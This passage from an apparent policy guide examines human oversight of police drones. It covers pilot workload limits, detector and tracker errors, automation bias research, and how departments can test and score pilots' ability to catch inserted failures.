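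A department can adapt the workload more simply by sending the next call to another pilot. The dispatch software already has to track how many drones each pilot is flying, and it could hold back new calls while a pilot has an unanswered alert or is following someone. This requires another available pilot, but not a brain scan or a model of the pilot's attention.

### A drone on its way and a drone in pursuit

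The number of drones matters less than what they are doing. On the way to a call, the X10's software plans the route, and the pilot mainly has to watch for aircraft and obstacles. The flight home is similar. Bry told the conference that drones originally failed to land in their docks on about one flight in 100, and now fail on about one in 1,000. At 27 flights a day, the department would have a failure roughly once every 37 days instead of every four. If Bry's current figure is right, a pilot can reasonably start a new call while the last drone flies home.

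Following a person needs far more attention. Bry rated Shadow, Skydio's automatic tracking, about equal to a novice or intermediate pilot. Skydio is training it in simulation to anticipate where a vehicle will go, so it can move before a building blocks the view. He hopes this will free the operator to interpret the video or manage another aircraft. By Bry's comparison, the tracker isn't ready to follow an armed suspect through a city while the supervisor works on something else, because a department would hardly let a novice pilot do that.

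The fan-out formula gives a similar answer. If a pilot can leave a pursuit unchecked for only 15 seconds, and each check with a radio message takes 20, the result is 1.75 drones, which in practice means one. Even this assumes that the pilot knows when to check. A drone alerts its pilot when the battery is low but not when it has started following the wrong person, so the automatic dispatcher would count that pilot as free.

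At Fort Huachuca, only one of the four people at the screens flew the MQ-9. Better automatic flight could reduce that pilot's work, but it wouldn't identify the people in the scrub.

A department could therefore set a limit for each task instead of one for the whole shift. These limits are cautious starting points for a trial, and the department should be free to lower or raise them based on the test results.

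| What the drones are doing | Starting limit for one pilot |
|---|---|
| Preplanned patrols of closed sites | Four |
| Flying to calls or returning to docks | Two |
| Watching a stationary scene | One, plus one returning |
| Following a person or guiding armed officers | One |

The limit has to change during a mission, because a routine call can become a pursuit in seconds. Suppose the red jacket pilot is also watching a traffic collision through a second drone when the robber starts to run. A colleague should take over the second drone. On the X10, a pilot can take over a drone in flight only if they aren't already operating another, so nobody could do this if everyone in the crime centre were flying. The multi-drone software may have changed this restriction.

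The pilot could send the second drone home and let officers in a patrol car handle the collision. If the pilot keeps both drones, the robber may go under the railway bridge while the pilot is counting damaged cars. When the pilot looks back, the drone is flying normally and a person in a red jacket is in the middle of the picture, but that person may not be the robber.

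## Check the AI's choice of mission and its detections

When the pilot looks back and finds a red jacket in the middle of the screen, software has already made several judgements about what is there. It may have chosen the mission, drawn a box around the person and tracked them from one video frame to the next. The officers hear over the radio which way the robber went, but nothing about these judgements.

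### From a firework to a police stop

Suppose a firework goes off behind a block of flats. A sensor classifies the sound as a gunshot, and a drone launches automatically. Its detector labels a man's folded umbrella as a rifle. When he walks behind a parked van and another man comes out, the tracker switches to the second man. The pilot radios that an armed man is heading north, and officers stop him at gunpoint.

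| Step | Evidence that could reveal the error | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert launches the drone | The sound recording; video of people watching fireworks | Anyone who reviews the sound; the pilot, once the drone arrives |
| The detector mislabels the umbrella | A closer view, or one from another angle | The pilot and anyone else watching the video |
| The tracker switches to another man | The few seconds of video on either side of the van | The pilot, if watching at that moment |
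| The pilot relays the label | The difference between what the pilot saw and what the software reported | Only the pilot, unless an officer asks |
| Officers stop the man | His empty hands | The officers, at close range |

The best evidence comes last, when the officers may already have drawn their weapons. Earlier errors also make later ones more believable. A pilot who expects a gunman is more likely to accept that a long, thin object is a rifle, and the officers may then treat the gunshot alert and the rifle sighting as separate pieces of evidence that there is a gunman.

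### When a sensor launches the drone

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police agencies, describes automatic dispatch as the next stage for these programmes. Either a 911 call or a gunshot sensor can trigger the dispatch. SoundThinking (2025), which sells the ShotSpotter sensors, advertises a drone that launches automatically on an alert and often arrives within one to three minutes.

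A person can still check the sound before an automatic launch. According to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drone as First Responder Inside Omaha PD's Real-World Integration*, a human reviewer confirms the gunfire before the alert goes out, and the whole process takes about 60 seconds. Patrol officers also receive the recording. Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response* describes a faster product in which software filters out likely false alarms and the drone launches in under 10 seconds. It mentions no human reviewer. If these vendors' claims are right, the faster system saves less than a minute by leaving out the person who would check whether the sound was gunfire or a firework.

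The best argument for launching anyway is that a drone can easily check the alert. Police Magazine notes reports of sensors mistaking fireworks and backfiring cars for gunshots, and suggests that a drone could save an officer the trip. This works only if officers wait for the drone's report. In the Omaha system, they get the alert at the same time as the crime centre, so they may already be driving to the scene. The pilot should also be careful about declaring a false alarm when the street is empty, because a real gunman may have run away.

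An assessor should ask what share of the launches from each trigger were for real incidents. Missed incidents are harder to count, because a call that the software rejects produces no flight. The department can review a sample of the rejected 911 calls, but this won't work as well for gunfire if SoundThinking is right that about 80% of it goes unreported.

### A person twelve pixels wide

Engineers train an aerial detector on pictures with a box round every person. For each new frame, the detector produces boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the screen shows those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also puts boxes round more bushes and bins.

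Drone images often give the detector very little detail about a person. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres. A typical person in these images is 12 pixels wide and 19 high, and the smallest are about 4 by 12. At the typical size, a shoe is roughly one pixel high. A camera directly overhead shows mostly hair and shoulders, while a shallower angle shows more of the body but lets vans and trees block the view.

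Thermal cameras can find people in the dark, but they show heat instead of colour. A pilot who switches to thermal at dusk can no longer see that the jacket is red, the main detail the shopkeeper reported. Warm pavement and vehicles can also resemble a pedestrian at this size. The detector's confidence changed when Zhang and Su put the same people against different backgrounds.

Tracking can also introduce errors. The software usually predicts where the person will be in the next frame, then picks a nearby box that looks similar. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which is mainly about vehicles, explains that targets seen from a drone are small and look alike, and that bridges, trees and buildings often hide them. When a target reappears after several frames, the tracker may give it a new identity.

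If the screen shows identity numbers, the pilot can at least tell from a new number that the tracker lost the person. The pilot gets no such sign if a stranger comes out from under the bridge about where the software predicted the robber would be, and the tracker gives the stranger the robber's number. The tracker can also swap the numbers of two people who cross paths, again without any sign. The 2026 paper's tracker combines motion, box overlap and appearance to reduce identity errors. This probably helps more in telling a white van from a black one than in telling apart two people in red jackets.

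### What the test scores leave out

Detectors can do well in daylight and fail almost completely in other conditions. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on two public collections of search-and-rescue pictures, HERIDAL and SARD. In clear conditions, the detectors found about 75% to 79% of the people in HERIDAL's high-altitude pictures of wilderness and 88% to 89% of those in SARD's lower-altitude video frames of actors. The researchers then altered the pictures to simulate bad conditions. The table gives the results for one detector, YOLOv11, at the most severe level of each condition.

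| Condition | People found, SARD | People found, HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| Glare from water | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Motion blur | 47.8% | 0.3% |
| Smoke | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| Dust | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The severe low-light setting left about 1/22 of the original light, which the paper compares to dim dusk. None of the three detectors found anyone at that setting. On 300 real dusk and night pictures from another collection, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may not explain the whole failure, because those were city scenes, unlike the ones it had trained on, and the researchers didn't test it on the same scenes by day. Extra training on darkened pictures raised the result on simulated low-light pictures from zero to 19%, but the detector still found only 4 people in the real ones.

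The large differences for rain and blur come at least partly from the test itself. The researchers scaled both effects to the size of the picture, so the blur on HERIDAL's much larger frames was several times longer relative to a person. A vendor's figure for rain therefore means little unless the vendor also states how many pixels a person occupied.

If the detector misses someone in the dark, the screen looks the same as it would over an empty field, so the pilot sees no mistake to correct. Glare also caused false alarms. On the SARD dataset, it raised one detector's false boxes from 33 to 655, leaving only about half of its boxes correct. The paper is a preprint by two authors at a high school, but their code is public, so a police force could run the same tests on its own detector.

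Even a realistic test of this kind scores each picture separately. A drone takes many pictures of the same person, so a mission may go better than the score suggests. But the score counts any correctly marked person as a success, including the stranger in the second red jacket. It also leaves out the pilot and the officers.

The labels used to score a detector can be wrong too. For *AeroBelief* (2026), a reviewer rechecked 70 judgements about whether a target appeared in an aerial photograph, without seeing the original labels or the detector's scores. The reviewer agreed with 61. After a second person checked the other nine, the researchers changed eight of the original labels. They had deliberately included difficult cases among the 70, so the rest of the collection probably has a lower error rate.

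### Twenty false alerts for one wanted person

A detector with good scores can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Suppose police scan 1,000 people, one of whom is wanted, with a system that flags 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

*true alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95*

*false alerts: 999 × 0.02 = about 20*

*chance that an alert is right: 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) = 4.5%*

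About 20 alerts are false for each true one because innocent people far outnumber wanted people. If the wanted person has gone home, the screen looks much the same, but all 20 or so alerts are false.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 20 | 4.5% |
| A reviewer rejects 90% of false alerts and keeps 90% of true ones | 0.86 | 2 | 30% |
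| The system wrongly flags 0.1% of people instead of 2% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| Police scan only 50 people, including the wanted one | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |

Narrowing the search helps as much as making the software 20 times less prone to false alerts. A drone that reaches the shop within a minute and looks only at people leaving it has a large advantage over one that scans the whole town centre.

The same problem affects searches by clothing. If ten of the 1,000 people are wearing red jackets, software that identifies every colour correctly will flag all ten, and at least nine of them are not the robber. The problem also affects number plate checks. The digital rights group EFF reports that Flock Safety promotes its police drones as flying plate readers, which could check many cars in a shift.

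A long run of false alerts also changes how carefully people look. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people had to notice when two photographs showed different faces. Participants missed about 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. A pilot who has correctly rejected 19 alerts may reject the twentieth out of habit. A pilot may also get used to trusting a tracker that is usually right, and miss the one time it switches targets under the bridge.

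### People who see what the label says

Automation bias affects people with drone experience too. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search missions to 78 online workers and seven experts who worked with or flew drones. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started to track it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there, even though they could have checked the video on the screen.

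The researchers concluded that the software's explanations made the bias worse, but their evidence is rather weak because every recording included some kind of explanation. They did find that detailed explanations could hinder understanding. When two drones reported events at once and one was wrong, workers who saw short explanations understood 39.5% of the situation, compared with 32% for those who saw detailed ones. Only about a fifth of the workers said they had looked at both drones' video.

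In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They answered first, then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it.

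Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates people's distrust. They count 1,592 trials for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if they included every easy trial with AI advice. Many of those people may already have had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

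Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that the same people overruled many of a simulated system's correct answers and often failed to correct its wrong ones, even on pairs of faces that people normally find easy. In five experiments, volunteers compared one set of 84 pairs unaided, then a second set for which some of them saw the system's answer first. Those helped by a system that was more than 90% accurate did better than they had unaided, but worse than the system alone. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make the result less accurate, at least when the reviewer is an untrained volunteer looking at unfamiliar faces.

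### Scores, second reviewers and looking first

A confidence score might help the pilot decide which alerts to doubt, provided the score is reliable. If the software gives a group of detections a score of 0.8, about eight in ten should be correct. In Zhang and Su's thermal tests, detectors with similar detection results differed in how reliable their scores were. One common method of correcting the scores made them less reliable. The method counts a detection box as wrong if the box overlaps too little with the person. For someone four pixels wide, a box two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high counts as wrong.

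Even a reliable score may help only modestly. Mueller and colleagues had 110 people judge 160 pairs of faces, a tenth of which showed two different people. Everyone judged each pair first unaided, then with a face recognition system. About half saw a similarity score, and the rest saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount, but those who saw the score were more suitably cautious. Those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match" and were overconfident about the pairs that were difficult for the system. The system made no errors on these faces, so the experiment couldn't test whether a score helps people catch errors.

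A second reviewer helps most when they look independently. In the *AeroBelief* check, the second person agreed with the first on five of the nine disputed judgements, so difficult pictures may stay difficult even with more reviewers. Expertise doesn't always help either. Carragher and Hancock describe a study in which passport officers and students looked for a person among eight faces suggested by a recognition system. Both groups were wrong more than half the time. The table's assumption that a reviewer rejects 90% of false alerts is therefore optimistic for a blurred picture taken from 120 metres up.

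People and machines have done better together when each judged separately. Carragher and Hancock review studies of *fusion*, in which researchers average independent ratings from a person and an algorithm. The average can be more accurate than either rating alone. Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine* reports that a forensic face examiner combined with an algorithm also did better than two examiners working together, probably because a person and an algorithm make different mistakes, while two people often make the same one. Examiners normally have better pictures and more time than drone pilots do, so pilots may not benefit as much.

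This suggests that the pilot should judge the picture before seeing the AI's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed people pairs of faces with an algorithm's supposed verdict, which was right only half the time. People's ratings moved towards the verdict whether or not it was right. However, Mueller's and Kahn's participants all judged first, so neither experiment could compare that order with seeing the AI's answer first. Judging first is still worth trying because it takes only a few seconds, which the red jacket pilot can spare.

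People shouldn't have to search every picture without help, though. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) describes manual inspection of aerial photographs as slow, tedious and error-prone for most people. A sensible compromise is to have the detector select part of the picture and show it to the pilot without the label.

### Why accident records miss these errors

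The investigations at Nogales, Poole and Buttonville began because an aircraft had hit something. A drone that follows the wrong man returns to its dock undamaged, and its pilot may have no accident to report to an aviation authority. If officers stop the man, apologise and let him go, the only record may be a complaint or a line in the dispatch log. Neither is likely to include the fact that a tracker switched targets behind a van, because the officers probably never knew.

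An assessor can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean accident record about how often a programme misidentifies people. The Dallas phone incident is evidence that a pilot can correct a mistaken report, but that mistake came from a caller, not software. To find the software's errors, an assessor would have to compare the drone's video and radio messages with what officers found when they reached the person. Complaint files and court records may include some of the serious cases. The department also needs to keep the video long enough for somebody to request it.

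### A checking procedure for the red jacket

While the drone is on its way, the pilot notes every detail in the shopkeeper's description that could distinguish the robber from other people in red jackets, such as black shoes, a bag or a limp. When the software marks someone, the pilot compares the unmarked video with these notes. If a colleague is free, the pilot asks them what the marked person is wearing, without first saying who it might be.

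Agrawal and colleagues suggest taking pictures from other heights and angles if something partly hides the target. They would also require confirmation before the drone tracks a target in weather its detector wasn't trained for. Police could apply the same rule at dusk.

| Moment | What the pilot does | What the pilot says on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks a person | Compares the video with the description | "Possible match, red jacket, heading east. I can't see the shoes." |
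| A closer view shows black shoes | Asks a colleague to look independently | "Jacket and shoes match. I haven't seen the face." |
| The person goes under the bridge | Stops the tracking and widens the view to cover both exits | "Track lost at the railway bridge. Don't stop anyone on my earlier directions." |
| Someone in a red jacket comes out | Treats them as a new person and starts the comparison again | "Red jacket leaving the bridge. Not confirmed as the same person." |
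| The new person has white shoes | Withdraws the identification and gets an acknowledgement | "Shoes don't match. This is not our suspect." |

The pilot reports what is visible and what isn't, and leaves out the software's percentage, because an officer can look for black shoes but can't check a "92%". The pilot should also make clear who reported the robbery, so that the officers don't mistake the drone's description for a second witness account.

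Retracting the alert as soon as the track is lost may let the robber get away, although officers can still watch the exits and follow at a distance. If the pilot retracted the alert every time a lamp post blocked the view, officers would soon ignore the alerts. A practical rule is to retract after any gap in which another person could have taken the target's place. The pilot would then retract the alert if a busy railway bridge hid the target, but not if a tree on an empty street did.

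In the border version, the camera is thermal, so the analyst can't tell people apart by jacket colour. Before the group meets the second one, the analyst can count the people in it and note whether any of them is a child or is carrying something. If the analyst marked four people and the tracker is following five after the groups cross, the analyst should withdraw the report and tell the agents to wait.

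## Test intervention in practice and record the results

A pilot may know the radio calls for a lost track and still forget them in the ninth hour of a shift, while a colleague is asking about another drone. To find out whether this happens, an assessor has to make the tracker fail and watch what the pilot does.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The second is an empirical test, in which people oversee the system for a set time while an assessor records whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. The Dorset pilot over Poole had a return-to-home button and a written emergency procedure to hand, and so would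 have passed the checklist.

Checklists take little effort, and Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test for questions a checklist can't clearly answer. Whether a pilot can act in time is one of those questions. They also warn that these tests need people who know how to run studies, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. The second warning gives a department good reason to test its own control room, even if the vendor has tested a different one.

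### Put failures into ordinary work

The assessor should write down what counts as success before the first trial.

| Failure | How to insert it | The crew has handled it if |
|---|---|---|
| Route error | Load a simulated route that runs into a crane | The drone stops or turns before it comes within a set distance of the crane |
| Intruding aircraft | Add a helicopter to the simulated airspace, sometimes without an ADS-B signal | The drone is clear when the two are closest |
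| Lost link | Cut both links in the simulator, or over an empty field | The pilot recognises the loss, warns the people affected and has someone clear the landing place |
| Tracker switches to another person | Have two people in red jackets cross out of sight | The officers acknowledge the withdrawal before they approach anyone |
| False detection | Label an umbrella as a rifle on recorded video | The pilot doesn't report a rifle |

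Simulation is better for testing responses to unexpected failures. A dispatcher can send a simulated call to the pilot's usual desk, with the normal number of drones in the air and the radio on. The pilot may realise that the call isn't real, but shouldn't know whether anything will go wrong. Most simulated calls should therefore be uneventful, and some of the failures should come near the end of a full shift. Another pilot has to cover real calls during the test.

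Live flights add wind, real delays and real video quality. A safety pilot should be in command and ready to take over, so the person under test will probably expect a problem. Test conditions should match the job. Thompson puts the theoretical detection range of the thermal cameras on Ontario police drones at about 300 metres, so a night exercise with actors 50 metres away would be too easy. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* for the Chula Vista police allows flights beyond the pilot's sight at or below 200 feet in controlled airspace, so a test there should put the helicopter at that height too.

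Some drills have to be done in a simulator. In June 2026 the FAA gave Flying Lion, a Californian drone company, a waiver that allows one pilot to fly four drones. The company's training flights must still follow the ordinary Part 107 rules, so it can't train a pilot on four real drones at once. Drills also shouldn't put false reports on a radio channel where armed officers might act on them.

If the simulated helicopter broadcasts nothing and the pilot never learns it is there, the trial still counts as a miss. The pilot did nothing wrong, but the trial tests the whole system, and a real helicopter would have been just as hard to detect.

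### Score noticing, deciding and acting separately

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into four steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring depends on whether the right information is available and whether the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on the person's ability to act, including their authority, skill and willingness, and on whether a workable action exists at that moment. The framework builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which also requires the person to have self-control. Testing pilots late in a shift is one way to find out how much self-control they have left.

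The steps are fairly easy to turn into a score sheet. The numbers here are invented and cover 20 trials in which the tracker switches to another person.

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Share of failures noticed; time from the failure to the pilot's first remark or action | 18 of 20 noticed |
| Assess the risk | Share correctly understood, judged from what the pilot said and did | 16 of those 18 |
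| Decide and intervene | Share followed by effective action before the deadline; time to that action | 14 of those 16 |
| Outcome | Share that ended without simulated harm | 15 of 20 |

The crew succeeds about nine times in ten at each of the first three steps, but it handles only 14 of the 20 failures, or 70%. The outcome is slightly better because in one trial the officers noticed the wrong shoes themselves. The assessor shouldn't credit the pilot for that luck.

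Timing of effective action stops when the drone is out of danger or the officers have acknowledged the correction. Pressing a button isn't enough, as the Dorset pilot found. Failures that nobody noticed have no reaction time, so an average leaves them out and overstates how well the crew performed. The share of all failures that the crew handled before the deadline is a safer measure to report.

A pilot could catch every tracker error by withdrawing every identification. The assessor therefore has to count unnecessary interventions as well, using the uneventful calls. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a branch of psychology that separates how well people tell a fault from normal behaviour from how readily they report one. Its usual measure is:

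*sensitivity = z(share of failures caught) − z(share of normal calls interrupted)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A pilot who catches 90% of failures and interrupts 10% of normal calls scores 2.6, while one who catches 98% but interrupts 40% scores 2.3. The second pilot catches more failures mostly by intervening more readily, and the department may lose many useful flights as a result. With only a few trials per pilot, these scores are very rough, so they are better for comparing two alert designs than for ranking colleagues.

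The framework doesn't provide a pass mark. It defines effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm, and its template has spaces for the user to fill in decision thresholds and measurable outcomes. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But these exercises described oversight without measuring how well anyone did it, and the paper lists evaluation among the unsolved problems. A police force can use the framework to decide what to measure, but will have to set the thresholds itself.

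### Few interventions can mean two things

Suppose pilots intervened in three of a department's last 1,000 flights. The software may have failed three times and the pilots caught every failure, or it may have failed 30 times and the pilots missed 27. The flight log would look the same in both cases because it does not record errors that nobody noticed. Programme managers and vendors will tend to prefer the first explanation.

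The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has dealt with a similar problem in office work. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Reviewers also need to be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system. If a pilot was reprimanded for withdrawing an alert that turned out to be correct, a low intervention rate afterwards may be a result of the reprimand.

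People can also check one kind of output and accept another without checking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who assessed the successful candidates but rubber-stamped the rejection of those the software had marked red. A drone pilot might likewise examine everyone the detector marks but never search the parts of the picture where it marked nobody.

Inserting failures deliberately removes the ambiguity because the assessor knows how many there were. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar method, "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The guidance covers the UK GDPR, but police work largely comes under separate data protection rules, so a force would be using the method voluntarily.

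### Fifty-nine trials without a miss

If a crew handles a share *p* of failures, and the trials are independent, its chance of handling *n* in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. An agency that wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its crews handle at least 95% of failures needs enough trials that a crew at exactly 95% would rarely get through them all:

*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 trials*

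The confidence figure means that a crew whose true success rate is 95% or lower will pass the test by luck no more than one time in 20.

Five successful drills are weak evidence by this standard. A crew that handles only 80% of failures will pass all five about a third of the time. Five successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the crew handles at least 55% of failures.

But even a good crew, one that handles 99% of failures, has only a 55% chance of completing the 59-trial test without a miss. The agency can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a miss or two.

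| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a crew handling 99% of failures passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The agency must choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 59 trials and extends them to 93 only after a miss, a crew whose true success rate is exactly 95% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Independence is harder to achieve than the number. After several trials, a pilot learns what the inserted failures look like. Pilots also differ, so ten successes by one very alert person say little about everyone else. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

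*effective trials = trials / (1 + (trials per pilot − 1) × correlation)*

Suppose a department with 40 pilots runs all 59 trials on one of them, and results from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.2. For a claim about the department, those trials provide as much evidence as about five independent ones. Spreading them over eight pilots raises that to about 26, which supports a claim of 89%. The 0.2 is an assumption that can't be checked with a test that has no misses. Testing all 40 pilots once or twice each would be better. A small department can test everyone, but it will have to test new recruits as they join.

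If 59 trials are split among five types of failure, each type gets about 12, and 12 successes support a claim of only a 78% success rate for that type. Supporting a claim of 95% for each of the five types takes 295 trials. For detect-and-avoid systems, the FAA measures detection of aircraft that broadcast their position separately from detection of those that don't, because a system that finds every aircraft in the first group may find none in the second (*Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*).

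If one simulated call in four contains a failure and each call lasts 20 minutes, testing 59 failures takes about 79 hours of pilots' time, and testing 295 takes just under 400. A large police department can spare the time for the smaller test. A department with three pilots probably can't spare the time for the larger one, but it could pool its trials with other departments that use the same drone, software and procedures, then run a shorter test of its own.

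Whether 95% is good enough depends on how often the failure occurs. If equipment fails once every 111 days, the rate reported in the trade press, missing one failure in 20 leaves one unhandled about every six years. If a tracker switches targets once a day, missing one in 20 leaves about 18 unhandled a year. For an approaching helicopter, an agency may well want 99%, which requires 299 trials without a miss.

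### Keep a record that someone can replay

When a crew misses an intervention, the assessor needs a record that shows at which step they failed. An investigator can use the same kind of record after a real incident, provided that all the clocks are synchronized.

| What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Automation mode | Whether the pilot or the software was steering, and whether a command changed the mode by accident |
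| Alerts as shown | Whether the warning had a sound, which screen it was on and what else was there |
| Video as the pilot saw it | Whether the crane was visible in time; the drone's own recording may be sharper and has no transmission delay |
| Commands sent and received | Whether the pilot was late or the link was slow |
| Link state in both directions | Whether the picture had frozen or commands had stopped arriving |
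| AI boxes, labels, scores and identity numbers | Whether the tracker gave any sign that it had changed targets |
| Software versions and settings | Whether a later replay uses the same tracker and thresholds |

The radio recording belongs with these, along with the name of whoever was in command and the number of drones they had. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues propose logs that nobody can alter, tools for replaying incidents, and a record of the software's intermediate calculations. For a tracker, those calculations might include how closely each person near the bridge matched the original target.

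A full log of every flight would preserve personal information about the people below. Thompson warns that police drones may collect too much of it on the way to and from calls. A department could keep complete records of flights with an alert, an intervention or a complaint, plus a random sample of the rest, and delete the others once any legal retention period has passed. It shouldn't delete them within days, because someone officers stopped by mistake may take weeks to complain.

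### What approvals, manuals and training standards ask for

The Flying Lion waiver requires the control station to display each drone's height, position, speed, signal strength and battery condition, among other things, in real time. This covers part of the table, but a requirement to display data does not require anyone to save it. The company must also document its pilots' training and skills demonstrations. Before operations, the pilot must send the drones to predetermined waypoints and hold them there until somebody confirms their positions by eye. This is a sensible check of the drones, but it tests very little of the pilot's ability.

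The FAA's evaluation guide comes closer to a test of intervention. Evaluators judge collision avoidance after the manoeuvre is complete, and they add up the seconds that the observer, the pilot and the drone need. The guide estimates that an observer takes at least 10 to 20 seconds to identify an aircraft, work out its direction and tell the pilot. The applicant supplies a "reasonable" time for the pilot, but this needn't be measured. The FAA doesn't approve the manuals that Part 107 applicants submit, so a department can't offer its manual as proof that the procedures work. The guide appears to be about five years old, and practice may have changed.

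The State of Oregon's *Oregon Public Agency UAS Operations and Policy Manual Template* tells agencies to plan, brief, document and review every flight in proportion to its risk. An agency could make deliberately introduced failures part of that review, but a supervisor could also complete it just by reading a flight log.

Of these documents, the ICO's guidance is the most useful to an auditor. The ICO asks organisations for a test plan that states the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. It also asks them to log every override with the reasons and report the results to senior management. Organisations choose the sample size themselves, so one could run only five drills and still provide everything the ICO asks for.

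Training standards concentrate on flying skill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed ten drone tests, five of basic manoeuvres such as accurate landings and vertical climbs, and five of camera work such as circling an object to identify it. The National Fire Protection Association's standard for public-safety drones refers to them as a way to measure pilots' proficiency, and Frazier describes them for police readers on Police1. The tests produce scores, which most oversight rules do not. But because the pilot in these tests is already flying and expects to fly, they don't measure whether someone who has been watching software fly for an hour would notice a problem and take over.

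ASTM, which publishes technical standards for many industries, sets minimum training for police and other emergency services in its *Standard Guide for Training for Public Safety Remote Pilot* (2020). ASTM calls this only the first level and says it covers general, field and search skills. According to iTeh Standards, ASTM's broader *Standard Guide for Training for Remote Pilot in Command* (2023) contains a matrix for assessing both knowledge and performance, but completing the course doesn't amount to certification. The public summaries of the two guides don't mention taking over from automation, so a department that relies on the guides would need to check the full texts, which cost $72 each.

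DroneLife reports that many agencies have found the ASTM standards hard to navigate, and that a training programme launched in 2025 combines three of them. ASSURE, a university-led research alliance, has a programme with the FAA, NIST and local agencies to train and certify first responders. That programme would be well suited to developing a common takeover test. In a simple version, the drone would start a NIST manoeuvre under automatic control and then drift without warning, and testers would time how long the pilot takes to bring it back on course. This would test both noticing the drift and correcting it, with equipment many departments already have.

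### What a failed test should change

The remedy should depend on the step at which the crew failed. If pilots catch tracker errors when flying one drone but miss them when flying three, the department should reduce the number of drones. If they notice the failure but are too busy on the radio to respond, it should add a second person. If they see an alert but misunderstand it, it should change the alert. If they fail only at dusk or only during pursuits, it can restrict those missions. If neither the crew nor the software can prevent a serious harm, the department shouldn't use that function.

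It should then repeat the test, since a new alert may cause new mistakes. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to retest, for example after a software update or a change of staff. A reasonable rule would be to run a full test after any change to the tracker, the alerts or the number of drones per pilot, and a short one when a new pilot joins.

Grounding the whole programme also puts people at risk. Without their drone, the Dallas officers would have arrived expecting the man with the cellphone to have a gun. A failed tracker test doesn't justify ending such flights, because the pilot can still fly to the address and describe what the camera shows. If 3 of the 27 daily missions involve following somebody, the department can turn off automatic tracking for those three and fly the other 24 as usual. The ICO recommends preparing this kind of fallback and agreeing how long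 the developers have to fix the fault.

The argument for continuing flights is weaker when they endanger people who gain nothing from them and haven't agreed to the risk, such as passengers in a helicopter. If crews keep failing to avoid a simulated helicopter at 400 feet, the drones should stay lower until a retest, even if that means they take poorer pictures and can't reach some calls.

A chief who has already bought 15 docks will be tempted to continue after a failed test. Before the first trial, the department should put in writing the pass mark and what happens if the test fails. Someone outside the drone unit should choose which failures to test. The department should also promise pilots that it won't use their results for discipline. Otherwise they may withdraw every alert in the simulator, and the department will learn little about how they handle alerts on real missions.
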